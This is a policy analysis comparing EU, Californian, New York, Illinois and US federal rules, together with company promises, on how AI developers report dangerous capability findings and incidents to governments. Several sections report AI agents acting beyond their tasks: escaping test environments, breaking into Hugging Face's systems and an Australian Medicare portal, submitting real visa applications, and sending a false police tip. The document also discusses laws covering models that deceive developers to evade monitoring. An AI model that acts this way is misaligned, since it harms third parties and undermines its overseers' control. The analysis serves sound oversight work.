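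For capability findings, New York's law differs mainly in who receives them. The state is creating an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law and make rules. The office will share enforcement against large developers with the state's attorney general, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. If its rulemaking authority covers the content of internal-use summaries, the office could require companies to name the model and include the test results, without new legislation. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

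Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It closely follows the other two laws (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026) but adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. This duty begins in January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year, and the penalties match New York's (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026).

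The auditors will check whether companies comply with their own safety frameworks, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights explains in *Show Your Work* (2026). New York passed a similar requirement but removed it after months of negotiations heavily influenced by the industry. An audit could reveal that a company skipped a test it had promised to run, but it would not help much if the framework sets no deadline for deciding on a finding.

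Congress could override all three state laws, and SB 53 explicitly yields to federal law where the two conflict. An executive order of December 2025 set out to challenge state AI laws, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which also surveys American law, explains that overriding them generally takes an act of Congress. A court could also strike down a state law. California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) offered the state advice on how to do it in *Trust but Verify*. They describe the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy, which is a fair defence of its modest requirements. But that purpose also makes the thin content of the internal-use summaries a more serious flaw, since they should be among the best evidence the state receives.

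### Voluntary promises

Companies have also promised to inform governments, and some of these promises include findings that the laws do not cover. In its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind says it "aims to share" information with appropriate government authorities when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety.

Unlike the state laws, a capability finding can trigger this promise whether or not the model is released. But the promise applies only if the company concludes that it has failed to control the risk. A developer that discovers an extremely dangerous capability but believes its safeguards are adequate has nothing to share under this wording. OpenAI reached that kind of conclusion about Astra before releasing it in September. A government might want to hear about such a model so that it can check whether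 the safeguards are good enough. The words "aims to" weaken the promise further, and the framework sets no deadline.

Anthropic made a firmer commitment in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, which said it "will notify" a relevant US government body if a model needed protections stronger than ASL-2, its baseline standard at the time. Claude Opus 4 met that condition when Anthropic applied ASL-3. This commitment had no deadline either, but its trigger was much better because it depended on a decision the company had to make anyway, and Anthropic could not avoid giving notice by arguing that the new protections had dealt with the risk.

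In its 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to publish its capability results for major releases and its reasons for going ahead, with redactions where necessary. This informs governments along with everyone else, but only at release. OpenAI went further in August 2026, when it publicly warned about Astra while the model was still under development. It deserves credit for that, but another company could have said nothing until release without breaking a similar promise.

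xAI's 2025 framework has the weakest wording of the four. If the company learns of an imminent threat of a seriously harmful event, it "may" notify law enforcement. By then, the problem is already close to an incident.

The companies that signed the commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit also agreed to give trusted bodies, including their home governments, more detailed information than they could safely publish, "as appropriate". This covers the biology details that a company would redact from a public report. But each company decides what is appropriate, and the commitments have no penalty for a company that decides to share nothing.

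A promise to a national government could be more useful than a filing with a state, because a body like CAISI has specialists who can examine a model and handle classified information. Companies could make the promise firmer without losing that advantage. Adding a deadline of, say, five days to Anthropic's old wording would be a good start, and would leave the company free to decide what to do about the model.

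### The duties compared

The table covers reports about capabilities and risk, not incidents, and shows the maximum penalties. Only large developers can face fines in California, New York or Illinois.

| Law or promise | What triggers it | Recipient | Deadline | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Training passes 10^25 operations, or the provider learns that it will | European Commission | Two weeks | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
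| EU Code: framework | Notification of a model; later updates | AI Office | Five business days after the company confirms the text | None under the Code itself; fines for breaching the Act |
| EU Code: Model Report | Release; a materially weaker case for accepting the risk; six-monthly updates | AI Office | By release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report; updates within five business days of confirmation | Same as for the framework |
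| California: framework | Status as a large developer; material changes | Public | 30 days for changes | $1 million per violation |
| California: transparency report | Release of a new or substantially modified model | Public | By release | $1 million per violation |
| California: internal-use summary | The reporting schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | $1 million per violation |
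| New York, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California | Public, and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Largely the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois: audit, from January 2028 | Status as a large developer | Independent auditor | Yearly | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Google DeepMind's promise | A critical capability with an unmitigated, material risk | "Appropriate" authorities | None | None |
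| Anthropic's 2025 promise | A model that needs more than ASL-2 protections | A US government body | None | None |
| OpenAI's promise | A major release | Public | At release | None |
| xAI's promise | An imminent threat of serious harm | Law enforcement | None | None |
| Seoul commitments | Details too sensitive to publish | Trusted bodies, including home governments | None | None |
| US executive order, revoked January 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations | Commerce Department | Ongoing; quarterly under the unfinished rule | No longer applies |

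## Incident reporting rules and the findings they miss

Governments receive most reports about AI models when a model is released or at the end of a quarter. Incident reports are due much sooner. From January 2027, New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, and signatories of the EU's Code of Practice have as little as two days. But these deadlines apply only to events that meet the definition of an incident. Most of the legal definitions depend on death, injury or serious damage, and a test result alone doesn't meet any of them.

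### California's "critical safety incident"

SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or a change to them or theft of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
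- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk.

California's rule on stolen weights requires a developer to file an incident report only once someone is hurt, even if a criminal group has stolen the weights of a model that could help build a biological weapon. The rule on catastrophic risk is narrower. On a strict reading, it applies only after harm that the law calls catastrophic has happened, meaning more than 50 casualties or over a billion dollars of damage.

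Only the deception rule can apply when nobody has come to harm. The model must have used "deceptive techniques" against its developer, so the ability to deceive is not enough, and the rule seems to leave out a model that misleads only an outside evaluator. The rule also excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion makes sense, because developers would have a reason to run fewer deception tests if they had to report every deception they found as an incident. But it leaves out the tests in which developers are most likely to find deception. The rule could apply if a model unexpectedly deceived its developer during a hacking test, provided the developer also concluded that the deception demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

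Neither of the year's best-documented capability findings would count as an incident under SB 53. Claude Mythos 5.1 did well on its virology tasks without deceiving or injuring anyone, and OpenAI's Astra broke out of a hardened browser because experts had set it that task. The legislature wrote in the bill's opening that timely incident reports would help the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that threaten the public, but the definition it adopted does little to serve that purpose.

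A developer must report an incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. This duty covers every frontier developer, including those exempt from the safety framework requirement because their revenue is too low. The report needs to include only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

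### New York and Illinois

In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) explain that New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition as California but allow only 72 hours to report. They found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met that definition.

New York's deadline also starts differently. Under the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't postpone its report by putting off a formal conclusion. This is an improvement on most rules for capability findings, where any deadline usually starts when the company reaches a conclusion.

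Reports will go to the state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust, which opened its portal for developers on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). Members of the public will also be able to report incidents. They will not see developers' reports, which are exempt from the state's freedom of information law, but from 2028 the office must produce a yearly summary without names.

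The office could also expand what developers must report. The rulemaking power in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* lets it consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". That wording seems broad enough to cover near misses, and perhaps capability findings. A developer might argue in court that the legislature deliberately limited urgent reports to critical safety incidents, but New York has at least a plausible way to fill the gap.

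### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". It defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

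This definition is broader than California's because it includes harm caused "indirectly" and has no minimum of 50 victims, so one death can be enough. But the system must still have led to harm, and the Act leaves many terms vague or undefined. For example, a company could dispute whether an intruder who copies files from a server and breaks nothing has done "serious harm to property".

The Code of Practice gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. Each period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the event is enough to require a report. The company can send what it knows at first, update an unresolved case at least every four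 weeks, and deliver a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This is sensible because it removes the main excuse for reporting late, that the investigation isn't finished.

The cybersecurity category is the Code's most important addition. It covers cyberattacks and the theft of model weights and, unlike California's rule, applies even if no one is injured. But such breaches are not among the Act's four outcomes, and under the Code's glossary, the Act's definitions take priority where the two conflict.

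The Code also defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Companies don't have to report near misses separately, even if they have had many and no serious incident. Near misses come up only as supporting evidence, when a company reports an actual incident and includes patterns it noticed while monitoring a model already on the market.

### The federal "control incident" and "near-miss"

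In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA took a different approach in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). NIST contributed through its AI testing centre, now called CAISSI, and CISA is the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. The administration now prefers the term "super intelligence" for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*), so the document is about present-day AI agents.

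A control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. It counts whether it happens during development, testing or ordinary use, and even if it affects no one outside the company. A near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

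Anthropic disclosed an example in October. The company had told a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form, but the copy failed to load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. No one was injured and serious damage would be hard to find, so the state laws and the EU's definition would probably not apply. But the model acted outside its task on a live government website, which fits the federal definition well.

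The document contains ten voluntary practices in five stages:

1. To prepare, companies give agents only the access they need, restrict their network connections, build ways to stop them quickly, score incidents by severity, run drills, and open a channel for outsiders to report problems.
2. To detect incidents, they monitor for unexpected activity and check that the monitors themselves work.
3. To respond, they preserve evidence and shut down the unwanted activity.
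4. To recover, they verify and strengthen containment before letting agents resume.
5. To report, they coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This comes close to naming a person who must decide, but the practices are voluntary, so a company that ignores them breaks no federal rule.

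A provision of California's law could give guidance like this more force. Cal OES may designate a federal guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to comply by following that document, and would violate California law if it failed to follow it. Cal OES would first have to decide that the October practices are strict enough, and no developer would have to choose this option.

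The federal definition is the broadest of the group, but the word "uninstructed" excludes most dangerous capabilities. Companies test for biology and hacking mainly because they worry that a model will do what a malicious person asks. A model that explained how to make a pathogen when asked would not cause a control incident, and Astra did not cause one when it followed the experts' instructions. The near-miss definition has the same limit because it covers only events that could have become control incidents.

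### The definitions compared

| Definition | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline | Recipient | Does a capability finding count on its own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California: critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception of the developer | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life or of serious injury | Cal OES; a suitable authority such as the police in the 24-hour cases | No |
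| New York, from January 2027: critical safety incident | Essentially the same as California | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger | The state's new AI office; a suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | No |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | Yes | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | No |
| EU Code: serious incident | Yes, though a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | Two, five, ten or 15 days from awareness of the model's involvement | Same as for the Act | No |
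| Federal practices: control incident | No | No binding deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No; an agent must have acted without instruction |
| Federal practices: near miss | No | No binding deadline | NIST, the NSA and CISA | No; an event must have created the risk of a control incident |

General American law imposes no broad duty on AI companies to disclose dangerous behaviour or alarming new capabilities before they cause concrete harm, according to the Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A bill in Congress would require reports of dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight, but it has not become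 law.

A company has to tell investors about matters that could affect its business, so investor protection rules may still make some findings public, such as the one on automated research in Anthropic's prospectus. A biology result that did not threaten revenue would be less likely to appear in a prospectus.

### The Hugging Face break-in under each definition

In July 2026, one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests led to a break-in at Hugging Face. It was the most prominent of that summer's incidents and had an identifiable victim, so if the reporting rules work for any test that goes wrong, they should work for this one.

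California officials said the break-in did not meet the state's mandatory reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The law's wording helps explain why. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury, and the damage was nowhere near a billion dollars. That leaves the deception rule. The models bypassed OpenAI's controls, and the exclusion for deception tests might not have applied because the evaluation was designed to test hacking. But a model can get through a barrier without deceiving anyone, and the state would also have had to accept that the episode demonstrated a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue that the rule applied, but the officials' conclusion seems more natural.

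The New York and Illinois laws were not in force in July. Even if they had been, they would probably have led to the same answer, because they use essentially the same definition, and the 72-hour deadline would not have started.

OpenAI notified the EU. The Code gave it a clear reason to, because a cyberattack by a signatory's model can be a serious cybersecurity breach, which signatories must report within five days. European Commission guidelines also include cybersecurity breaches among serious incidents. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that regulators assume a company that follows the Code is complying with the Act. A signatory that didn't report an attack on another company would risk losing that assumption of compliance.

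It is less certain whether the Act itself required the report. Fischer and Presta point out that the break-in caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious harm to property. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could decide that the Act's list of outcomes is complete and that a breach without one of them doesn't have to be reported.

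A separate difficulty is that the models that attacked Hugging Face were in internal testing, while the reporting duty belongs to companies that place a model on the EU market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary by Zhang Ying, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Andrš (2026), however, in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the Act. *Recital 115* also refers to serious incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, which suggests that legislators did not mean to ignore accidents before release. But a recital only helps courts interpret the law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

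*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Such a case is easy to construct from the wording of the rules. Suppose a company that has not signed the Code is testing a model it never intends to release. The model breaks into another firm's network, copies some technical files and leaves without damaging anything. The company can argue that its model is outside the Act, that a breach isn't one of the four outcomes, and that the Code's five-day deadline doesn't bind it. Each argument has a reasonable answer, but the company needs only one to succeed.

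There may already have been a case like this. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about another OpenAI security incident, "RubyGems", and was in contact with the company, but that OpenAI had not filed a formal incident report. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*, adds that the law is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be before it must be reported.

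OpenAI did file a report, but the AI Office judged it insufficient and opened an investigation, Fischer and Presta write. The office has demanded detailed information from both OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in cybersecurity tests, according to Stegmüller in *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

The break-in clearly met the federal definition of a control incident, but that definition did not exist until three months later. It would also have covered some of the warning signs, such as the unusual agent activity in late May and the server crash on July 4, which look like near misses or small control incidents. No law required OpenAI to report either event, because neither hurt anyone outside the company. If OpenAI had been reporting such events to the agencies, someone outside the company might have asked about them before the models reached Hugging Face. But OpenAI's own leaders did not see what the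 May signs meant, and officials reading a short summary might not have either.

### When the clock starts

Reporting deadlines usually limit the time between discovering an incident and telling someone about it. Two cases from the same summer show how much these deadlines can leave out.

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not hear about it until September. According to Fischer and Presta, OpenAI waited about a month after discovering the breach and then emailed an inbox for general public enquiries. The company later apologised, saying it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation.

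In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia Police Department during testing. Hoefer reports that Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised what they called a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the incident.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | June | July |
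| Detection | About a month before notification | Late September |
| Notification | September | Early October |
| Main delay after detection? | About a month | Probably no more than two weeks |

A strict deadline after discovery would have helped a good deal in the Australian case. OpenAI waited a month, which is twice as long as California allows and about ten times as long as New York will allow. New York's "reasonable belief" standard and the EU Code's staged reports also address OpenAI's reason for waiting, because neither lets a company delay its first report until its investigation is over. This comparison covers only timing, since neither case would clearly have met the American or European incident definitions.

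The same deadline would hardly have helped in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic might have met even California's 15-day limit, but for more than two months it did not know what its model had done. None of these laws sets a deadline for detecting an incident, and such a deadline would be hard to write because nobody can report what they have not noticed. A regulator can instead require good monitoring and logs. The federal practices cover both and also recommend a channel for victims to contact the developer. Police in Philadelphia had received the tip in July, but such a channel helps only people who suspect that an AI model is responsible.

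Companies can also delay telling the public. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory, and Google disclosed it nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta cite this case and the Australian one to argue that companies still largely decide how and when to report.

Timing is harder still for a capability finding, because a model may acquire a dangerous skill at some unknown point in training and the developer may not test for it until weeks later. An outsider could check only the date of the test result, so a deadline that started then would be much harder to postpone than one that starts when the company decides what the result means.

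### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's brief starts from the observation that the public learned of the summer's incidents through researchers, the companies involved, their victims and government evaluators. Mandatory reporting had not brought them to light. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses;
2. include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use;
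3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses;
4. require more reliable ways of tracing an action to the AI agent responsible;
5. specify which data developers must preserve;
6. encourage early and candid reports by trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some of the legal consequences of what it reports;
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

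Tracing agents and preserving data would have helped most in Philadelphia, where the delay was in detection. Covering models in testing would settle the EU's argument about whether the law applies to unreleased models. The independent investigations would replace an arrangement in which METR and Redwood Research could examine the Hugging Face break-in only with OpenAI's permission and within the limits it set.

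The last recommendation comes closest to a duty to act. California's incident rules require Cal OES to review a developer's report, but they don't require the developer to fix anything or Cal OES to check whether it has. Under GovAI's proposal, the developer would have to produce a plan, and someone would have to check whether the developer carried it out. That would be a substantial change, and probably more valuable than shortening the deadline from 15 days to three.

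### Would candid reports be used against the company?

Hoefer warns that legal risk may discourage companies from reporting incidents fully. A good incident report records what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew. Those details help others prevent the next failure, but a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want them too. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to write as little as possible, or to decide that an ambiguous event was not an incident.

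This concern has a real basis. Fischer and Presta explain that the main American law against hacking requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, which is hard to show when an AI system acted by itself. Merken and Scarcella note that prosecutors could instead argue that a company recklessly or knowingly allowed the misconduct. Evidence of what the company knew would then be central, and an honest report could supply it. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, but that exemption alone does not stop a court from ordering a company to hand over a report in a lawsuit.

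Aviation has a well-tested scheme for reporting safety problems. Since the 1970s, NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots and air traffic controllers. The aviation regulator generally does not penalise pilots for unintentional violations they report within ten days. The scheme does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA removes names from the reports and has no power to punish anyone, so people have little reason to hide their mistakes from it.

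The same bargain would suit near misses in AI. Nobody has been harmed, so no victim loses a claim when the company gets some protection, and the government learns about a weakness it would otherwise have missed. The bargain is much less attractive when an incident has a victim. Hugging Face should not lose the right to sue because OpenAI reported the incident promptly. A fair safe harbour could bar the government from basing a fine on the report itself, while leaving victims free to sue and investigators free to use other evidence. It should also exclude companies that conceal an incident or repeatedly fail to fix the same fault.

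A state can give only limited protection. California could promise not to fine a company over what it reported, but it could not bind federal prosecutors or the courts of other states. GovAI is right to propose pilots, because nobody yet knows how much protection companies would need to report candidly. A federal scheme would probably work better, since the agencies that wrote the October practices already want reports of near misses and do not prosecute AI companies.

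### Would wide definitions flood the recipient?

Requiring developers to report every near miss could produce an enormous number of reports. According to Johnson, many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have occurred over the summer of 2026. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* refers to an account of tens of thousands of incidents of misaligned behaviour. Even 10,000 reports a year would mean about 40 every working day. Cal OES must review each report a developer submits, so under a wider definition of a reportable incident, important reports could wait behind thousands of trivial ones.

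This is a good argument against sending every near miss to the government within 72 hours, but a much weaker one against collecting near misses at all. Companies could report the most serious events immediately and send the rest together each month, with the number of each type and a few examples. The EU Code already allows a company to combine similar serious incidents in one report. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also separates formal incident reports to a designated authority from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments. Most near misses belong in that exchange. NIST's November bulletin, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists incident information sharing as an area for future work.

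Sorting reports by severity requires a shared scale. The federal agencies recommend that companies score incidents but have left a common scoring system for future work. Until then, each developer will decide for itself which events are serious. OpenAI's staff would probably have given the strange activity in May a low score, and it would have gone into the monthly summary with everything else.

Regulators could reduce this problem by picking some low-scored events at random and requesting the underlying logs, which developers would still have if they followed GovAI's recommendation on preserving data. A few staff who understood the technology could do that work. They would miss some warnings, but each company would know that regulators might check any event it had labelled minor.

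Near-miss reporting would therefore be worth having, with urgent reports for serious events and a safe harbour for companies that report honestly, but it would not cover most capability findings. If all seven of GovAI's recommendations had been law in August 2026, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face break-in and probably some of the warning signs before it. It would not have had to report that Astra might have reached the Critical level, because by then Astra had only done well on tests.

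## What government recipients can do and what they must do

If OpenAI had reported its early evidence about Astra to a government in August 2026, officials' options would have depended heavily on which government received it. EU officials could have demanded documents and, with enough evidence, kept the model off the European market. California officials could have read the report and perhaps passed it on. UK and US federal officials could have asked for a meeting. No published law in any of these places would have required officials to decide how to respond.

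Legislators have given officials several rights to demand information from developers and a few powers to give them orders, but have imposed almost no duties on the officials who receive a finding.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office has the strongest formal powers of any recipient. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models and require changes, with fines for developers that refuse.

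The AI Office would normally start by requesting documents and information. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request and set a time limit, and a developer that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The developer then has to give access to the model, which can include its source code.

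The European Commission can then require the developer to comply with the Act, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can require the developer to reduce a risk only when an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so an alarming score in the company's own report is not enough by itself. These orders are legally called "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

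A developer normally gets at least ten working days to respond before the Commission decides on a measure, though the Commission can shorten this period in an emergency. If a model is already on sale when its Model Report arrives, customers may keep using it for months while officials request information, test the model and hear the developer's objections.

The power to restrict or withdraw a model also concerns the European market. The Office could stop a company from selling a model in France, but it probably could not halt a training run in California or stop the company's American staff from using the model there.

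So far, the Office has used its new powers in response to incidents. It demanded details from OpenAI and Anthropic about cybersecurity tests that went wrong, and it opened an investigation after judging OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient. This is an active start for four months of enforcement, but neither step restricted a model, and both followed events that were already public.

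The Act does not require the Office to respond to a finding. The Office "may" request information, conduct evaluations and require measures. Even a formal alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, only permits the Office to use its powers. A company that builds products on someone else's model can complain to the Office about a breach of the rules, but the Act sets no deadline for an answer.

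When someone complains to the Commission about a cartel, the Commission doesn't have to investigate, but it must examine the complaint. If it rejects the complaint, it must give reasons that the complainant can challenge in court. An outside evaluator who sends the AI Office a worrying test result has no comparable right.

The AI Office needs some freedom to choose its investigations, but that doesn't justify leaving a report of a newly crossed risk tier unanswered.

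### California's two agencies

California divides the work between the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which receives reports, and the attorney general, who enforces the law. Cal OES, which usually deals with wildfires and earthquakes, must review developers' incident reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, federal agencies or other state agencies. From 2027, it must also produce a yearly summary of incidents that does not name the companies.

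SB 53 contains no similar instruction for Cal OES to review the companies' summaries of risk from internal use, so the agency apparently does not have to assess them. The law also gives Cal OES no power to make a developer answer follow-up questions, hand over test data or provide access to a model.

The attorney general has more power and can issue subpoenas in an investigation under general state law. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties. Grounds for a suit include a missing report, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, and a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. If a developer had promised not to release a model that crossed a certain threshold and released it anyway, the state would have a good case.

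Winning that case would not take the model off the market. Even the smallest company that can face a penalty would lose less than 0.2% of its yearly revenue for a single violation. An inventive attorney general might try California's unfair competition law, which lets courts forbid unlawful business practices. But the release would have to break a law, and SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model.

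The legislature had considered going further. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. SB 53 replaced that approach with one that Ziosi and colleagues call "trust but verify", in which companies design their own safeguards and the state checks their claims. They also think California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment. That seems right, since an office that can't examine a model has little way to verify what a company says about it.

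### The White House accord and task force

The US government's most recent arrangements rely on cooperation with AI companies. On September 29, 2026, the White House unveiled an executive order and an industry accord, and the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The order also told federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence".

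*Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk signed the one-page accord, while Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which is a fair description because no court could enforce it. It contains no timeline and no penalties, so a signatory that kept a finding to itself might embarrass the White House but would not be punished under the accord.

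On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, critical infrastructure providers and the public. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and has no budget or statutory authority. Four officials lead it:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is the chair.
- Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is a vice chair.
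- Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).
- Scott Kupor runs the federal government's personnel office.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force then commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on threats to cybersecurity and infrastructure, on biosecurity, and on "model control and accountability", but did not discuss any new laws or rules.

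The deadline applies to the task force's own planning. It doesn't require the task force to answer a company that reports a dangerous capability in the meantime.

Michael's assignment may prove more important. He is to build a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other issues. Most of the named examples are things that have already gone wrong, so a biology score from an unreleased model would have to count as one of the "other issues". Michael could explicitly include such scores when he designs the system and name the official who must assess them. Neither change would cost much, though making companies take part would probably require a law.

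After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force's four leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification, weak corrective measures or "a failure to take responsibility". They did not say when a notification would count as late or how the task force would respond to a late one.

### Borrowed powers and threats

The task force has no legal powers of its own, but its leaders have some through their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents and testimony and seek orders against unfair or deceptive business practices. It was already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026).

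The FTC could act on a finding if a company had misled its customers about it. The commission would have much weaker grounds to act against a developer that described a dangerous model honestly. Ferguson's two roles also put companies in an awkward position. The task force wants them to report problems early and candidly, but Ferguson, one of the people asking, is also investigating two of them. Their lawyers may therefore be wary of disclosure. The inquiry into METR could also make evaluators more careful about what they write down.

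Michael has threatened to go further, vowing in an interview to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that don't cooperate with the government, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Export controls could hurt a developer badly, because AI companies have customers in most countries and employ many foreign researchers. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send controlled technology abroad, and it can treat showing that technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export. The Biden administration wrote a rule in January 2025 that would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May, before companies had to comply.

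This threat is informal leverage, and it may well work, because a company that expects trouble over its exports has a good reason to cooperate with officials. But export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so they are poorly suited to a model whose danger lies in what Americans might do with it. The company also can't be sure what would count as cooperation. And the threat doesn't oblige officials to act on a finding, even when the company cooperates.

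CAISI, the testing centre at NIST, has specialists who could judge a technical finding, but it has no power to demand access to a model or delay its release. Other officials decide what happens to its results, and no published rule requires them to respond.

The government may do more than the formal arrangements show. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking and electronic spying agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them down. According to VandeHei, the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models" in something like "a secret regulatory regime".

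If that is accurate, American officials have been using a veto that no published rule mentions. They may have used it wisely, but outsiders cannot tell which results lead to a rejection or who decides, and a company that disagreed would not know where to appeal. A developer with a new finding could not be sure that it was supposed to report it.

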